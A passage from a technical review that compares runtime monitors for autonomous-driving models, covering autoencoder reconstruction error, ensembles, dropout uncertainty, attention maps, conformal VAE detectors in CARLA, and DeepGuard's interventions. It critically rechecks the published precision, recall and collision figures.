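The models give similar steering angles on images like those in the training set, but their angles can differ on other images. If four out of five models steer straight ahead and the fifth steers 10 degrees to the right, the variance is 16, or a standard deviation of 4 degrees (our arithmetic). A new sky colour that affects none of the steering angles leaves the variance unchanged, so some of the harmless novelty that raises reconstruction error doesn't affect this method.

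Grewal and colleagues describe ensembles as a white-box method, one that uses the inner workings of the driving model. In the mutant test, however, the ensembles apparently had no access to the model that was driving. The researchers trained new models on sunny images, kept only those that could drive several laps without a failure, and applied them to the images recorded during the mutants' drives. The ensemble's score therefore depended only on the image, like the autoencoder's.

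An ensemble of healthy models can't detect that a mutant is about to miss a bend, but it can detect that the car is somewhere that is hard to steer from. A mutant that fails 11 times a lap probably spends much of its time in such places. The comparison therefore suggests that a monitor can do well with only the image if it measures how hard the image is to steer from rather than how hard it is to reconstruct. The comparison doesn't show how well an ensemble would detect an isolated mistake by a car in the middle of the road.

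An ensemble also misses mistakes that all its members share. If every model was trained on the same incorrect labels, they could all predict the same wrong steering angle.

An ensemble of five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image on Grewal and colleagues' computer, compared with 12.8 for the autoencoder, so computing time is no obstacle to using a small ensemble.

### One driver with random gaps

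Dropout, which Stocco and Tonella used to recognise false alarms, gives a similar measure from a single model. The model processes the same image several times, with different neurons switched off each time, and the measure is the spread of its steering angles. The driving model needs dropout layers for this, so engineers may have to modify and retrain it. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and the best switched off 5% of neurons and used 32 passes.

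Uncertainty was studied as a predictor of crashes before SelfOracle. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) compared several uncertainty measures in the Udacity simulator and found mutual information the most promising predictor of crashes. Mutual information is high when repeated passes through the network each produce a confident prediction but the predictions disagree, and low when every pass is uncertain in the same way, as might happen at a fork in the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019) applied dropout to both steering and throttle in CARLA, with a driving model trained in one town and tested in another.

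In the largest recent test, high uncertainty was strongly associated with failure but did not reliably predict it. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The share that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination rose about 15-fold, from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. An alarm for every drive in the most uncertain group would still have been false 85% of the time.

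### Where the driving model looks

ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the steering. Stocco and colleagues compute the map as the derivative of the steering angle with respect to the image, *h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*. Because this derivative varies sharply from one frame to the next, they add random noise to 20 copies of each frame and average the resulting maps. The bright areas of the map follow the edges of the road in ordinary driving, but some of the brightness often moves to the background before a failure.

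They tried three ways to turn a map into a score: its average brightness, the change in that average since the previous frame, and the reconstruction error of a second autoencoder trained on maps from ordinary driving. The third uses the same technique as SelfOracle but applies it to what the driving model responds to instead of to the whole scene. The second and third scores each caught 99% to 100% of the mutants' failures.

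ThirdEye did examine the mutants themselves, which makes it the fairest test here of a monitor with access to the driving model. But its recall may be near-perfect only because a mutant's different weights make its attention maps look unusual all the way round the track, in safe stretches as well as before failures. An alarm that stayed on throughout a mutant's drive would catch every failure, and none of its false alarms would be counted, because Stocco and colleagues set the threshold and counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by the healthy DAVE-2.

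The recall figures fit this explanation because they hardly fall between one and three seconds before the failure. Stocco and colleagues attribute this steady performance to the mutants' constantly high internal uncertainty. An alarm triggered by that uncertainty would be useful for rejecting a bad model before anyone drives with it, but it would not predict when the car will leave the road.

### Does the model contradict itself?

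Another approach is to change the image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering. If a monitor mirrors the image, for example, the steering angle should keep its size and change direction:

$$f(\text{mirror}(x))\approx -f(x)$$

If the two sides differ greatly, the model has given at least one wrong answer, and the monitor can detect the error without knowing the right answer. Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations. Ayerdi and co-authors proposed a monitor called MarMot that uses them to supervise a driving model. Grewal and colleagues cite MarMot but did not include it in their comparison.

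Consistency checks can detect errors on familiar images, where reconstruction error is of little use, but they miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a car that goes straight on at a right-hand bend may do the same when the image is mirrored, and so pass the check. Training on flipped images also taught many of the Udacity models to be consistent, whether or not they were correct.

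### Where the autoencoder won

The autoencoder was much more competitive in altered weather. In Grewal and colleagues' extreme conditions, it caught 95% of failures and dropout caught 96%, but the autoencoder had far higher precision (72% against 22%). In moderate weather, both caught about five in six failures, and the autoencoder again had higher precision (44% against 26%). Over all three sets of failures, the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

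The autoencoder also beat ThirdEye in both kinds of weather, although some of ThirdEye's low precision comes from its looser threshold. In extreme weather, the autoencoder scored 92% on F3, a measure that favours recall, slightly above the five-model ensemble's 87%. The five-model ensemble caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, a problem the 50-model ensemble did not have.

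The 2022 study had found the opposite about ThirdEye, with an F3 of 80% in extreme weather against 33% for the autoencoder. The 33% looks wrong, because the autoencoder's published precision (23%) and recall (87%) in those conditions give an F3 of about 68%. The same formula gives 74% for moderate weather and 70% for the mutants (our arithmetic), much closer to the published 69% for each. ThirdEye would still be ahead, but by much less than the 142% Stocco and colleagues report.

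The 2024 comparison has its own bias. Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold using the same failures on which they scored it. They also picked the best dropout and ensemble versions from dozens of candidates, but tested only one version each of the autoencoder and ThirdEye, both taken from earlier work. The autoencoder was the best one from the original SelfOracle paper, which compresses each image to two numbers. A better-tuned autoencoder might narrow the gap in the weather tests. Tuning is unlikely to help much with the mutants, because a more accurate autoencoder would reconstruct the familiar road before a missed bend even better.

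### When new images score like old ones

A monitor sometimes can't separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, although the four cases assume it can. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) reported an example in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They trained a VAE on camera images from a remote-control car in one building and tested it on images from another, with different corridors, floors and walls. For each image they calculated the VAE's negative log-likelihood, which is closely related to reconstruction error and should be higher for unfamiliar images. The scores from the two buildings overlapped considerably.

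The overlap therefore comes from a real vehicle, not from a driving simulator. The same paper also includes simulated experiments, but these used a small car in corridors rather than on roads, with Bullet for physics and Panda3D for images.

McAllister and colleagues then tested whether the score could help prevent crashes. They assumed that the car could request help from a person and that this help always worked, so a good monitor would avert many crashes with few requests. The table shows the share of crashes averted in the new building.

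| Monitor | Car drives itself 50% of the time | Car drives itself 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| VAE likelihood alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| Collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with VAE translation | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Requesting help at random half of the time would prevent about half of the car's crashes. Using the VAE likelihood to decide when to request help prevented fewer than a quarter, which is worse than chance. The images before crashes must therefore have looked more familiar than average. This may be because the camera image just before a car hits a wall is mostly plain wall, which is easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

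In the last row, the same VAE instead turns an unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking versions, and the collision predictors make a prediction for each. If only the floor colour is new, the versions differ in ways that don't affect the prediction, but an unfamiliar obstacle leads to different predictions, and the car requests help. This method improved nearly every predictor in the study at most settings, though not the ensemble at 90%.

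The collision predictors had a large advantage because they learned from recorded crashes, which are cheap to collect with a toy car and very expensive with a real one. The Udacity experiments were also easier for an autoencoder, because heavy rain or darkness changes almost every pixel. The comparison still undermines the idea that reconstruction error measures danger in every setting, since it was high before most crashes in one setting, while a closely related score was lower than average in another.

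### The planner's own output

If the image alone isn't enough, a natural next step is to look inside the driving model. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) tested whether that is necessary. It studied VAD, an end-to-end planner that predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, on recordings of real driving. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's.

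A small network trained to predict these failures from 512 numbers inside the planner reached an AUC-ROC of 0.868. Another small network reached 0.924 using only 24 numbers that describe the vehicle's state, the driving command (such as an instruction to turn left) and the planned path, all available without access to the planner's internals. Adding the 512 internal numbers to these 24 gave 0.917, so the internal numbers brought no measurable improvement.

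Part of this advantage is circular, since the planned path also determines whether the frame counts as a failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on things the 24 numbers don't include. For plans that touched the edge of the road, the visible information still did better (0.818 against 0.780). For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the two were equal, at about 0.70. No car followed any of these plans, so the study measures bad plans rather than crashes.

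The result most relevant to autoencoders comes from a less prominent test. Advani and colleagues measured how unusual each frame's front-camera features were compared with the training data, without using any examples of failure. This score had an AUC-ROC of 0.500 for predicting large path errors or planned collisions, the same as guessing. It relies on the same reasoning as reconstruction error, though it is a different measure. The training and test frames come from the same dataset, so most of the planner's errors probably happened in familiar kinds of scene, where a novelty alarm would miss them.

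Novelty was of some use for LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around the car. Similar scores reached 0.64 to 0.73, but the network's visible output again did better, at 0.825.

A monitor that receives only the image lacks the information that was most useful in this audit. When the mutant in the 2022 example drove straight on at a bend, the image and the steering command were each ordinary, but their combination was wrong. A monitor could receive the command and the car's speed without access to the driving model's internals, and both are easy to record in the Udacity simulator. The Udacity comparisons included no such monitor, so nobody knows how much of the ensembles' advantage it would match.

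The audit's best monitors needed labelled failures for training, which SelfOracle's designers deliberately avoided. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) shows one way to obtain them. The method searches for situations from which a camera-guided aircraft will eventually stray while taxiing, then trains a classifier to recognise the images that lead to these failures. This classifier identified failures better than monitors based on uncertainty or on the controller's prediction error. SelfOracle's 765 recorded failures could be used to train a similar monitor for cars, but it would learn from only three tracks and a few kinds of weather, and might miss dangers the simulator can't produce.

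## What have experiments in CARLA found?

Monitors built on a VAE have detected unfamiliar rain, brightness and roads in CARLA within about a second. Most of these experiments measured how soon the monitor reacted to a change in the images, not how many crashes it predicted. A later and larger test used a VAE to pick moments in a safe drive when a small change might have caused a collision. Changes at these moments led to 66% more collisions than changes at random moments, but most of the extra collisions were of one type in one kind of traffic situation.

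### Ranks instead of a fitted curve

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, did without SelfOracle's Gamma curve. They set aside some ordinary frames for calibration, which the VAE did not train on, and recorded its squared error on each. When a new frame arrives with error *α*, the monitor counts the calibration frames with an error at least as large:

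$$p=\frac{\text{calibration frames with error}\ge\alpha}{\text{all calibration frames}}$$

If 102 of 2,040 calibration frames had an error at least as large as a new frame's, the new frame's p-value is 0.05. Statisticians call this ranking method conformal prediction. It assumes that new ordinary frames are interchangeable with the calibration frames, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. If the frames are interchangeable, about 5% of new ordinary frames have a p-value of 0.05 or less.

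At 20 frames a second, that is still one frame every second, so the monitor has to collect more evidence before it raises an alarm. Because a VAE draws each code at random, it can rebuild the same frame several times with slightly different results. Cai and Koutsoukos rebuild each frame *N* times and combine the *N* p-values into one number:

$$M_t=\int_0^1\prod_{k=1}^{N}a\,p_k^{\,a-1}\,da$$

When *a* is 0.5, for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the result by 5, and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.6. The integral averages over all values of *a* between 0 and 1, so there is no need to choose one. *M* becomes large only when many of the p-values are small.

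The last step is a running total, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log M_{t-1}-\delta\right)$$

For each frame, the monitor adds log *M* to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount *δ*. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold *τ*. One strange frame therefore has little effect, but a series of them soon sets off the alarm.

The table shows an example with one of the paper's settings: ten reconstructions, *δ* = 6, *τ* = 156, 2,040 calibration frames and 20 frames a second. For simplicity, we assume that all ten reconstructions have the same rank and every new frame is equally strange.

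| Calibration frames with an error at least as large | *p* | log *M* | Change in the total per frame | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 0.5 | −1.6 | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| 102 | 0.05 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 94 frames (4.7 s) |
| 20 | 0.01 | 19.2 | +13.2 | 12 frames (0.6 s) |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 43.6 | +37.6 | 5 frames (0.25 s) |

If no calibration frame had an error that large, the formula gives *p* = 0 and an infinite *M*, so the software has to replace the zero with a small positive number.

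The example also shows a weakness in Cai and Koutsoukos's statistics, which treat the ten p-values as independent. All ten come from the same image, so they are likely to be high or low together. One ordinary frame in twenty has a p-value of 0.05 or less. If all ten reconstructions have a p-value of 0.05, *M* is about 2,100, which ten independent p-values would reach at most once in 2,100 frames (our arithmetic). Successive frames also resemble one another. The false alarm rate is known only for the rank of a single frame, so engineers have to measure the alarm's own rate in test drives, as they do with SelfOracle.

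### Braking behind a stopped car in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor on an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary one from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a separate controller uses the estimate to stop the car one to three metres short. The network and the VAE trained on the same 8,160 images, with CARLA's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. The rain affects only the camera images and doesn't make the road slippery.

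The test used 200 short runs in which the rain grew heavier. The rain level stayed below 20 in 108 runs and went above 20 in the other 92. The VAE monitor raised an alarm in all 92. Across six settings, it raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 runs with familiar rain, and its average delay was 17.6 to 19.8 frames, just under a second.

This delay runs from the moment the rain passed 20 to the alarm. The experiment can't show the lead time between an alarm and a collision, because Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each run at its first alarm. For the same reason, it is also unknown how many of the 92 rainy runs would have ended in a collision. In one run they describe that did, the rain passed 20 after two seconds, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front.

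The monitor was very sensitive to rain. The rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so an average delay of 19 frames corresponds to a rise of at most two to ten points (our arithmetic). Many alarms must have come when the rain was only slightly heavier than in training, which was not necessarily dangerous.

The false alarm figures are based on little driving. Cai and Koutsoukos describe one ordinary run that lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs add up to about 13 minutes, and even no false alarms in that time would be compatible with a rate of up to 14 an hour (our arithmetic). Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for alarm settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate runs for this.

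One of the ordinary runs shows that an unfamiliar input need not be dangerous. When a speed limit sign came into view, the VAE reconstructed it poorly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. The disturbance was too brief for the running total to trigger the alarm, but a longer row of unfamiliar signs might have done so.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which was faster than reconstruction error. It trains a network to map ordinary images close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as the score. Among settings with no false alarms, its shortest average delay was 13.3 frames, compared with 18.5 for the VAE. Deep SVDD also took only about 2 milliseconds per frame. The VAE took 37 milliseconds for ten reconstructions and 75 for twenty, and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds.

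### An alarm for every painted line

In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor's response to danger more directly, using the end-to-end driving model that comes with CARLA. They used an attack devised by other researchers, in which black lines painted on the road are meant to make the car follow the wrong path. They ran 105 attacks on a car turning right, and the car crashed in 69 of them. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105, including the 36 without a crash.

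It therefore caught every crash, but its alarms did not distinguish attacks that caused a crash from those that didn't. A crash followed 66% of alarms, which is the same as the share of attacks that caused one. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and leave it to later research. They report no runs on clean roads in this experiment, so an alarm that was always on would have scored the same.

Including the driving task in the autoencoder can connect the monitor more closely to that task. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) returned to the emergency braking system with a VAE for regression, whose code is tied to the distance to the obstacle, the quantity that the monitored network estimates. The rest of the alarm works as before, with ten reconstructions per frame and a running total. The score should then respond more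 to changes that matter for judging distance than to other changes.

### Using the code instead of the picture

A monitor can also work without reconstructing the image. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) used only the encoder. They scored each latent variable by its KL term from the VAE's training loss, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for that variable is from a standard normal distribution.

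Most numbers in a code carry little information about the scene, so the researchers looked for the useful ones. They trained a β-VAE, which multiplies the distance term in the loss by a factor *β* (here 1.4) to make different numbers more likely to represent different features. They then compared scenes with different amounts of rain and light, and kept the five of the 30 numbers whose distances varied most. The monitor averages these five distances, ranks the average against 2,000 calibration frames to get a p-value, and combines the p-values of the last 20 frames to decide whether to raise an alarm, much as Cai and Koutsoukos did.

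Selecting five of the 30 numbers instead of using them all raised the F1 score from 85.9% to 95.8% in one comparison with the same autoencoder settings. The version with *β* = 1.4 reached 97.0%. Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall, but this doesn't affect F1, which treats the two alike.

They tested the monitor with DAVE-2 driving in one of CARLA's towns. Both networks had trained with rain and brightness settings from 0 to 50. Each test lasted 20 seconds, and the change came after two seconds:

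- rain rose from 40 to 60
- brightness rose from 25 to 60
- rain and brightness rose together, to 75 and 60
- the car drove on a stretch of road that was missing from the training images.

A fifth drive stayed within the training conditions. The next table compares the monitor's results with those of two alternatives, averaged over the four changes. All three methods ran on a single processor core.

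| Monitor | Average delay | Processing time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers from the code | 12.6 frames | 74 ms | 2.5 GB |
| VAE reconstruction error | 13.0 frames | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |
| Deep SVDD | 11.0 frames | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |

By our calculation, the code-based monitor reacted 0.03 seconds earlier than the one based on reconstruction error, which makes no practical difference. It used less memory but took longer per frame. The accuracy comparison is less informative, because each of the other networks was trained on variations in only rain or only brightness, while the β-VAE was trained on both.

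More usefully, the code can indicate what has changed. One of the five numbers responded mainly to rain and another mainly to brightness, so Ramakrishna and colleagues gave each its own alarm. When only the rain increased, the rain alarm came on and the brightness alarm did not. On the new road, the general alarm came on almost at once and both specific alarms stayed off. A car could use this information to choose a suitable response, such as relying less on the camera in heavy rain. But the researchers chose these numbers by varying rain and brightness, so the monitor can identify only the kinds of change that its designers anticipated.

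The monitor may also miss some unfamiliar images, because it treats only large distances from the standard cloud as strange. If an unfamiliar image, such as a nearly uniform grey one, produced a code close to the cloud, the monitor would rate it as very familiar.

None of these tests counted crashes. In one example drive, rain at a setting of 60 made DAVE-2 steer wrongly and hit a wall. Such weather can therefore be dangerous for this model, but the new road may have been harmless. The car moved at a constant 0.5 metres per second, about one mile an hour. It covered half a metre during a delay of 12.6 frames, and a car at 30 mph would cover 13 metres in the same time (our arithmetic).

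### Does a better score follow perception errors?

*Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Goyal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared novelty scores on driving-camera images with the errors of a network that estimates depth. A VAE's reconstruction error failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images in all the scenarios. Two other scores did fairly well and correlated highly with the depth network's error.

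One of the better scores, likelihood regret, also uses a VAE. It measures how much better the VAE could model an image if its encoder were adjusted for that image alone. The improvement is small for a familiar image, because the encoder already handles it well. It may also be small for an image that is merely detailed, such as one full of leaves, even if the reconstruction error is high. The adjustment has to be repeated for every image, which takes extra computation. The other score, SSD, measures distance among features that a network has learned from unlabelled images.

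*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the same ranking for changes in weather and lighting, and proposes using large pretrained vision networks instead. The poor result for reconstruction error is therefore partly due to this particular score, not to autoencoders in general. A correlation with depth errors is also more relevant to safety than detecting rain, though it is not the same as predicting crashes.

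### Looking for collisions that almost happened

The experiments above changed the weather, the road surface or the road. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2026) tested SelfOracle's VAE in sunny traffic, where the danger comes mostly from other road users. The study aimed to find faults in driving systems efficiently by starting from drives that had gone well and looking for near misses, a task the VAE was not designed for.

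The drives took place in Town10, a CARLA city map, in default sunny weather. Two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, used cameras and lidar to complete 120 routes through five kinds of traffic situation. Removing the routes on which a system had already broken a rule left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser.

They then followed three steps:

1. A ranking method chose up to four risky moments from each drive.
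2. The software cut out a clip from five seconds before each moment to five seconds after it.
3. CARLA replayed the clip four times with small changes, such as a different model of car nearby or a random change to the nearest vehicle's steering.

A good ranking method should choose moments at which these small changes cause many collisions. Naziri and Stocco compared three methods. The first chose moments at random. The second averaged the VAE's reconstruction error over short stretches of the route and chose the stretches with the highest averages. The third, their own tool Foresee, used the recorded positions, speeds and turning rates of all road users. It gave the highest priority to pedestrians and vehicles that crossed the car's path at close range, and checked whether slight changes in the car's motion would have brought it within two metres of another road user.

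The table gives the number of collisions in the altered replays, averaged over three repetitions and rounded.

| Driving system | Altered replays | Random | VAE | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 1,116 | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 695 | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 1,811 | 53 | 88 | 122 |

The VAE doubled the number of collisions for InterFuser but added only 13% for Transfuser. Even with Foresee, 93% of replays ended without a collision (our arithmetic). For InterFuser, the researchers also replayed clips centred on every second of every drive, which took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. The VAE produced 65, or 28% as many.

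Foresee's lead over the VAE is less certain than it appears from the totals. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the 2026 conference version of *Misbehavior Forecasting* reports a significant difference between the two in one of six InterFuser settings and none of the six Transfuser settings. It tests Foresee against each alternative but doesn't test the VAE against random choice.

### Where the VAE's gain came from

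The results for InterFuser vary greatly between traffic situations:

| Situation | Random | VAE | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody crosses in front of the car | 7.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| An obstacle appears after a turn | 14.3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Another driver runs a red light | 4.7 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 5.7 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Right turn into crossing traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

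The VAE did much better than random choice in two situations and worse in two others. In the situation with an obstacle after a turn, 31.7 of its 40 collisions were rear collisions, compared with 3.7 for random choice. Those 28 extra rear collisions account for 87% of the VAE's total gain with InterFuser (our arithmetic).

Naziri and Stocco don't explain this cluster. In other tests, they attribute rear collisions to the car driving too slowly, which suggests that another vehicle hit it from behind. If so, the front camera could not have shown the vehicle responsible. A plausible explanation is that the car was waiting behind an obstacle that filled much of the view and raised the reconstruction error, and that waiting made the car easy to hit. The error would then have been high where stopping was dangerous, but not because the VAE had detected the approaching vehicle.

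With Transfuser, the VAE found 13.7 collisions with pedestrians who crossed in front of the car, compared with 5.7 for random choice and 7.0 for Foresee. It did no better than random choice in any other situation. With InterFuser, the VAE found fewer collisions with crossing pedestrians than random choice did, 2 compared with 5. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the numbers are small and there were only three repetitions.

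Across both systems, the VAE found nearly as many pedestrian collisions as Foresee (15.7 against 16.3). The published total for Foresee is 25.3, which must be a misprint because the figures for the two systems are 9.3 and 7.0. The gap between the methods comes from side collisions with other vehicles. Foresee found 90 of these, while the VAE found 39, little more than the 34 found by random choice.

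### Why another car leaves little trace in the error

A car approaching from the side covers a small part of the image until it is very close. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view and a 4:3 image, a car seen side-on fills about 0.14% of the image at 40 metres and about 2.3% at 10 metres. If the VAE got every pixel of the car wrong by half the brightness range, the mean squared error would rise by 0.0004 at 40 metres and by 0.006 at 10 metres (our arithmetic). Both increases are smaller than the variation of about 0.010 among ordinary frames in SelfOracle's worked example from Udacity. At 30 mph, the car covers the last 10 metres in three-quarters of a second.

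The VAE may reconstruct another car accurately, since cars are a normal sight in a city. The danger comes from the car's speed and direction, which a monitor that reconstructs each frame separately can't measure. The same image could show a car about to stop at a red light or one about to run it.

Foresee had the advantage of exact data on every road user's movement, which the simulator supplies but a real car has to estimate. The replays also suited its method, because they altered the vehicle nearest to the car, and Foresee checks whether other road users come close. Naziri and Stocco later tested Foresee in four more towns and in heavy rain and fog, but they did not repeat the comparison with the VAE there, although heavy weather would have been the conditions most likely to favour the VAE.

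These collisions are hard to predict even from motion data. The researchers used the results of the exhaustive search to train a classifier on the distance, relative speed and time to collision in each close encounter. Its precision in predicting collisions was only 12% to 41%. Some collisions occurred even though the two vehicles had been more than 150 metres apart.

### What the replays can say about a live warning

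The replay test was narrower than the task of a live monitor. The VAE scored drives that had ended safely, and the software made its changes afterwards, so the VAE never processed the images that led up to a collision. Its score could identify only moments when a slightly different car or manoeuvre would have caused trouble.

A live monitor also has to determine whether to raise an alarm at all. The replay test used the four moments of a drive that the VAE scored highest, and replaying a harmless one wasted only some computing time. The study therefore gives no false alarm rate for uninterrupted driving. It gives no lead time either, because a collision counted wherever it occurred in the clip. Foresee's higher score doesn't mean it is a better live warning system, since it ranked the moments once the drive was over, with the whole recording available.

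Reconstruction error did have some use in sunny traffic, at least for InterFuser. A simple alternative selected moments when any road user came close and took them in order of appearance. With InterFuser, it produced 30 collisions, compared with 65 for the VAE. With Transfuser, it produced 34, more than either the VAE or Foresee, although it used about twice as many moments as Foresee.

### 151 training images or 125,000?

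How well Naziri and Stocco trained the VAE is unclear. They first report collecting 151 images at 20 frames a second, then describe a training set of 125,000 images collected at two frames a second, in line with an earlier paper. By our arithmetic, the smaller set would cover less than eight seconds of driving and the larger one more than 17 hours.

*Misbehavior Forecasting* probably trained its autoencoder on 151 images rather than 151,000. According to a footnote in the 2024 draft, the researchers deliberately reduced the training set because an autoencoder trained on too many images would also learn to reconstruct risky situations, and 151,000 images would not be a reduction.

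If the number really was 151, most of the town would have been new to the VAE. Its error would mainly have measured how far each scene differed from one short stretch of driving, so the experiment would have been a poor test of SelfOracle's method. According to the draft, the VAE also compressed each image to two numbers, a size that Stocco and Tonella had found too small in 2021. Naziri and Stocco maintain that they followed standard guidelines and their version performs competitively. Retraining the VAE on several hours of driving and repeating the 1,811 replays would show whether its 88 collisions reflect the method or the training set.

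## Can acting on the alarm prevent the crash?

A reconstruction-error alarm may well prevent crashes if the car responds to it, but nobody has convincingly measured how many. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) used such an alarm to slow and stop a car in the Udacity simulator. They report preventing 86% to 91% of the failures they predicted, but give no crash counts for drives with and without the intervention.

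### Why recordings can't settle it

SelfOracle only scored recordings. Stocco and Calzana left the car's response to alarms for future work. Once the car responds to an alarm, the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

If the alarm comes on as a car approaches a bend in heavy rain, and the car slows from 30 mph to 15, it reaches the bend later, when the rain may be lighter or heavier. At ten images a second, the car moves 0.67 metres between steering commands instead of 1.34 (our arithmetic), so the driving model has twice as many chances per metre of road to correct a bad turn. The car may get round the bend and then fail on a stretch of road where the car in the recording, put back on the track after its crash, had no trouble.

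The share of crashes prevented could be higher or lower than the monitor's recall. Slowing down once might avert several failures, including some that the monitor would have missed. But the car might still run wide at the lower speed, even after a timely alarm.

Stopping can also strand the car, because the error depends on the scene. If a car stops in fog because the error is high, the error stays high, and the car can't drive on until the fog lifts or a person takes over.

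### DeepGuard's three levels

Hussain and colleagues built DeepGuard on SelfOracle's method and modified simulator. They trained autoencoders on 120,624 images of sunny driving and set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. To detect a rising trend in reconstruction error, they used an autoregressive model, which predicts the next error from a weighted sum of recent ones. SelfOracle's moving average is the special case with equal weights.

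The response depends on the size of the error:

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.050 | None |
| 0.050 to 0.059 | Level 1: carry on if the rise is brief, and warn the driver above 0.055 |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Level 2: also reduce speed |
| 0.069 or more | Level 3: also brake to a stop, then hand control to the driver |

The Level 1 warning is a lane-departure warning, but DeepGuard doesn't measure the car's position. Hussain and colleagues assume that the car is leaving the centre of the lane when the reconstruction error rises.

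Matching the response to the size of the error is sensible, but the bands are narrow. An increase in error of only 0.019 takes the car from no response to an emergency stop, and in SelfOracle's worked example the error on ordinary sunny frames had a standard deviation of about 0.010. DeepGuard's autoencoders may vary less, but the paper gives one set of bands for three different autoencoders, though each should need its own. Hussain and colleagues also observed that most collisions happened above 0.069, and they don't mention using separate drives to choose the bands and to test them.

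### Predicted failures and prevented failures

The experiment used the same three driving models, three tracks and eight kinds of conditions as SelfOracle's. These are the results for DeepGuard's best autoencoder, the variational one:

| Driving model | Failures predicted | Reported recall | False alarms | Reported share of predicted failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 120 of 128 | 93% | 338 | 91% |
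| DAVE-2 | 184 of 220 | 83% | 309 | 88% |
| Epoch | 207 of 259 | 80% | 316 | 89% |

Multiplying the two percentages suggests that DeepGuard prevented 85%, 73% and 71% of all failures (our arithmetic), provided that its interventions caused none. But Hussain and colleagues published no counts for the prevention figures, and their paper doesn't explain how they knew that the car would have failed without the intervention. They count a prediction as correct if DeepGuard predicts a failure and successfully activates the response, so a needless stop in harmless rain could count as a prevented crash.

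A better test would run the same cars on the same tracks in the same weather, with and without the interventions, and compare crashes per mile. It would also include a car that slows down whenever it rains or gets dark, to show whether the autoencoder does better than that rule. Researchers should report how far each car got, because a car that stops at every alarm will seldom crash but may never finish a lap. The DeepGuard paper reports neither these comparisons nor the distances.

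The claim that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle is also weak. Hussain and colleagues copied the published SelfOracle figures but took DeepGuard's from new drives with different failures. They also dropped SelfOracle's fixed reaction period, so they may have counted alarms that SelfOracle's scoring would have rejected as too late. They criticise SelfOracle for starting its "healing" only after a failure, but "healing" refers to the recovery period in SelfOracle's scoring, not a response by the car.

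DeepGuard's 963 false alarms outnumber its 511 correct ones by almost two to one. A needless emergency stop does no harm in the Udacity simulator, because there are no other cars to hit the stopped one from behind.

### Other tests that act on an alarm

Very few studies have let this kind of monitor control a vehicle, and most of those used small robots. Richter and Roy's robot switched to a cautious controller when its autoencoder detected an unfamiliar input. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) tested emergency stops on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, using a VAE's compressed code instead of its reconstruction error. In *Demo Abstract* (2022), Yuhas and Easwaran dropped confetti in front of a Duckiebot to imitate snow. Their detector responded in under 800 milliseconds and stopped the robot before it hit anything or left the road. Without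 confetti, the robot reached the end of the track with no false alarm. The demonstration shows that a small onboard computer can stop a robot in time, but not how many crashes the method would prevent.

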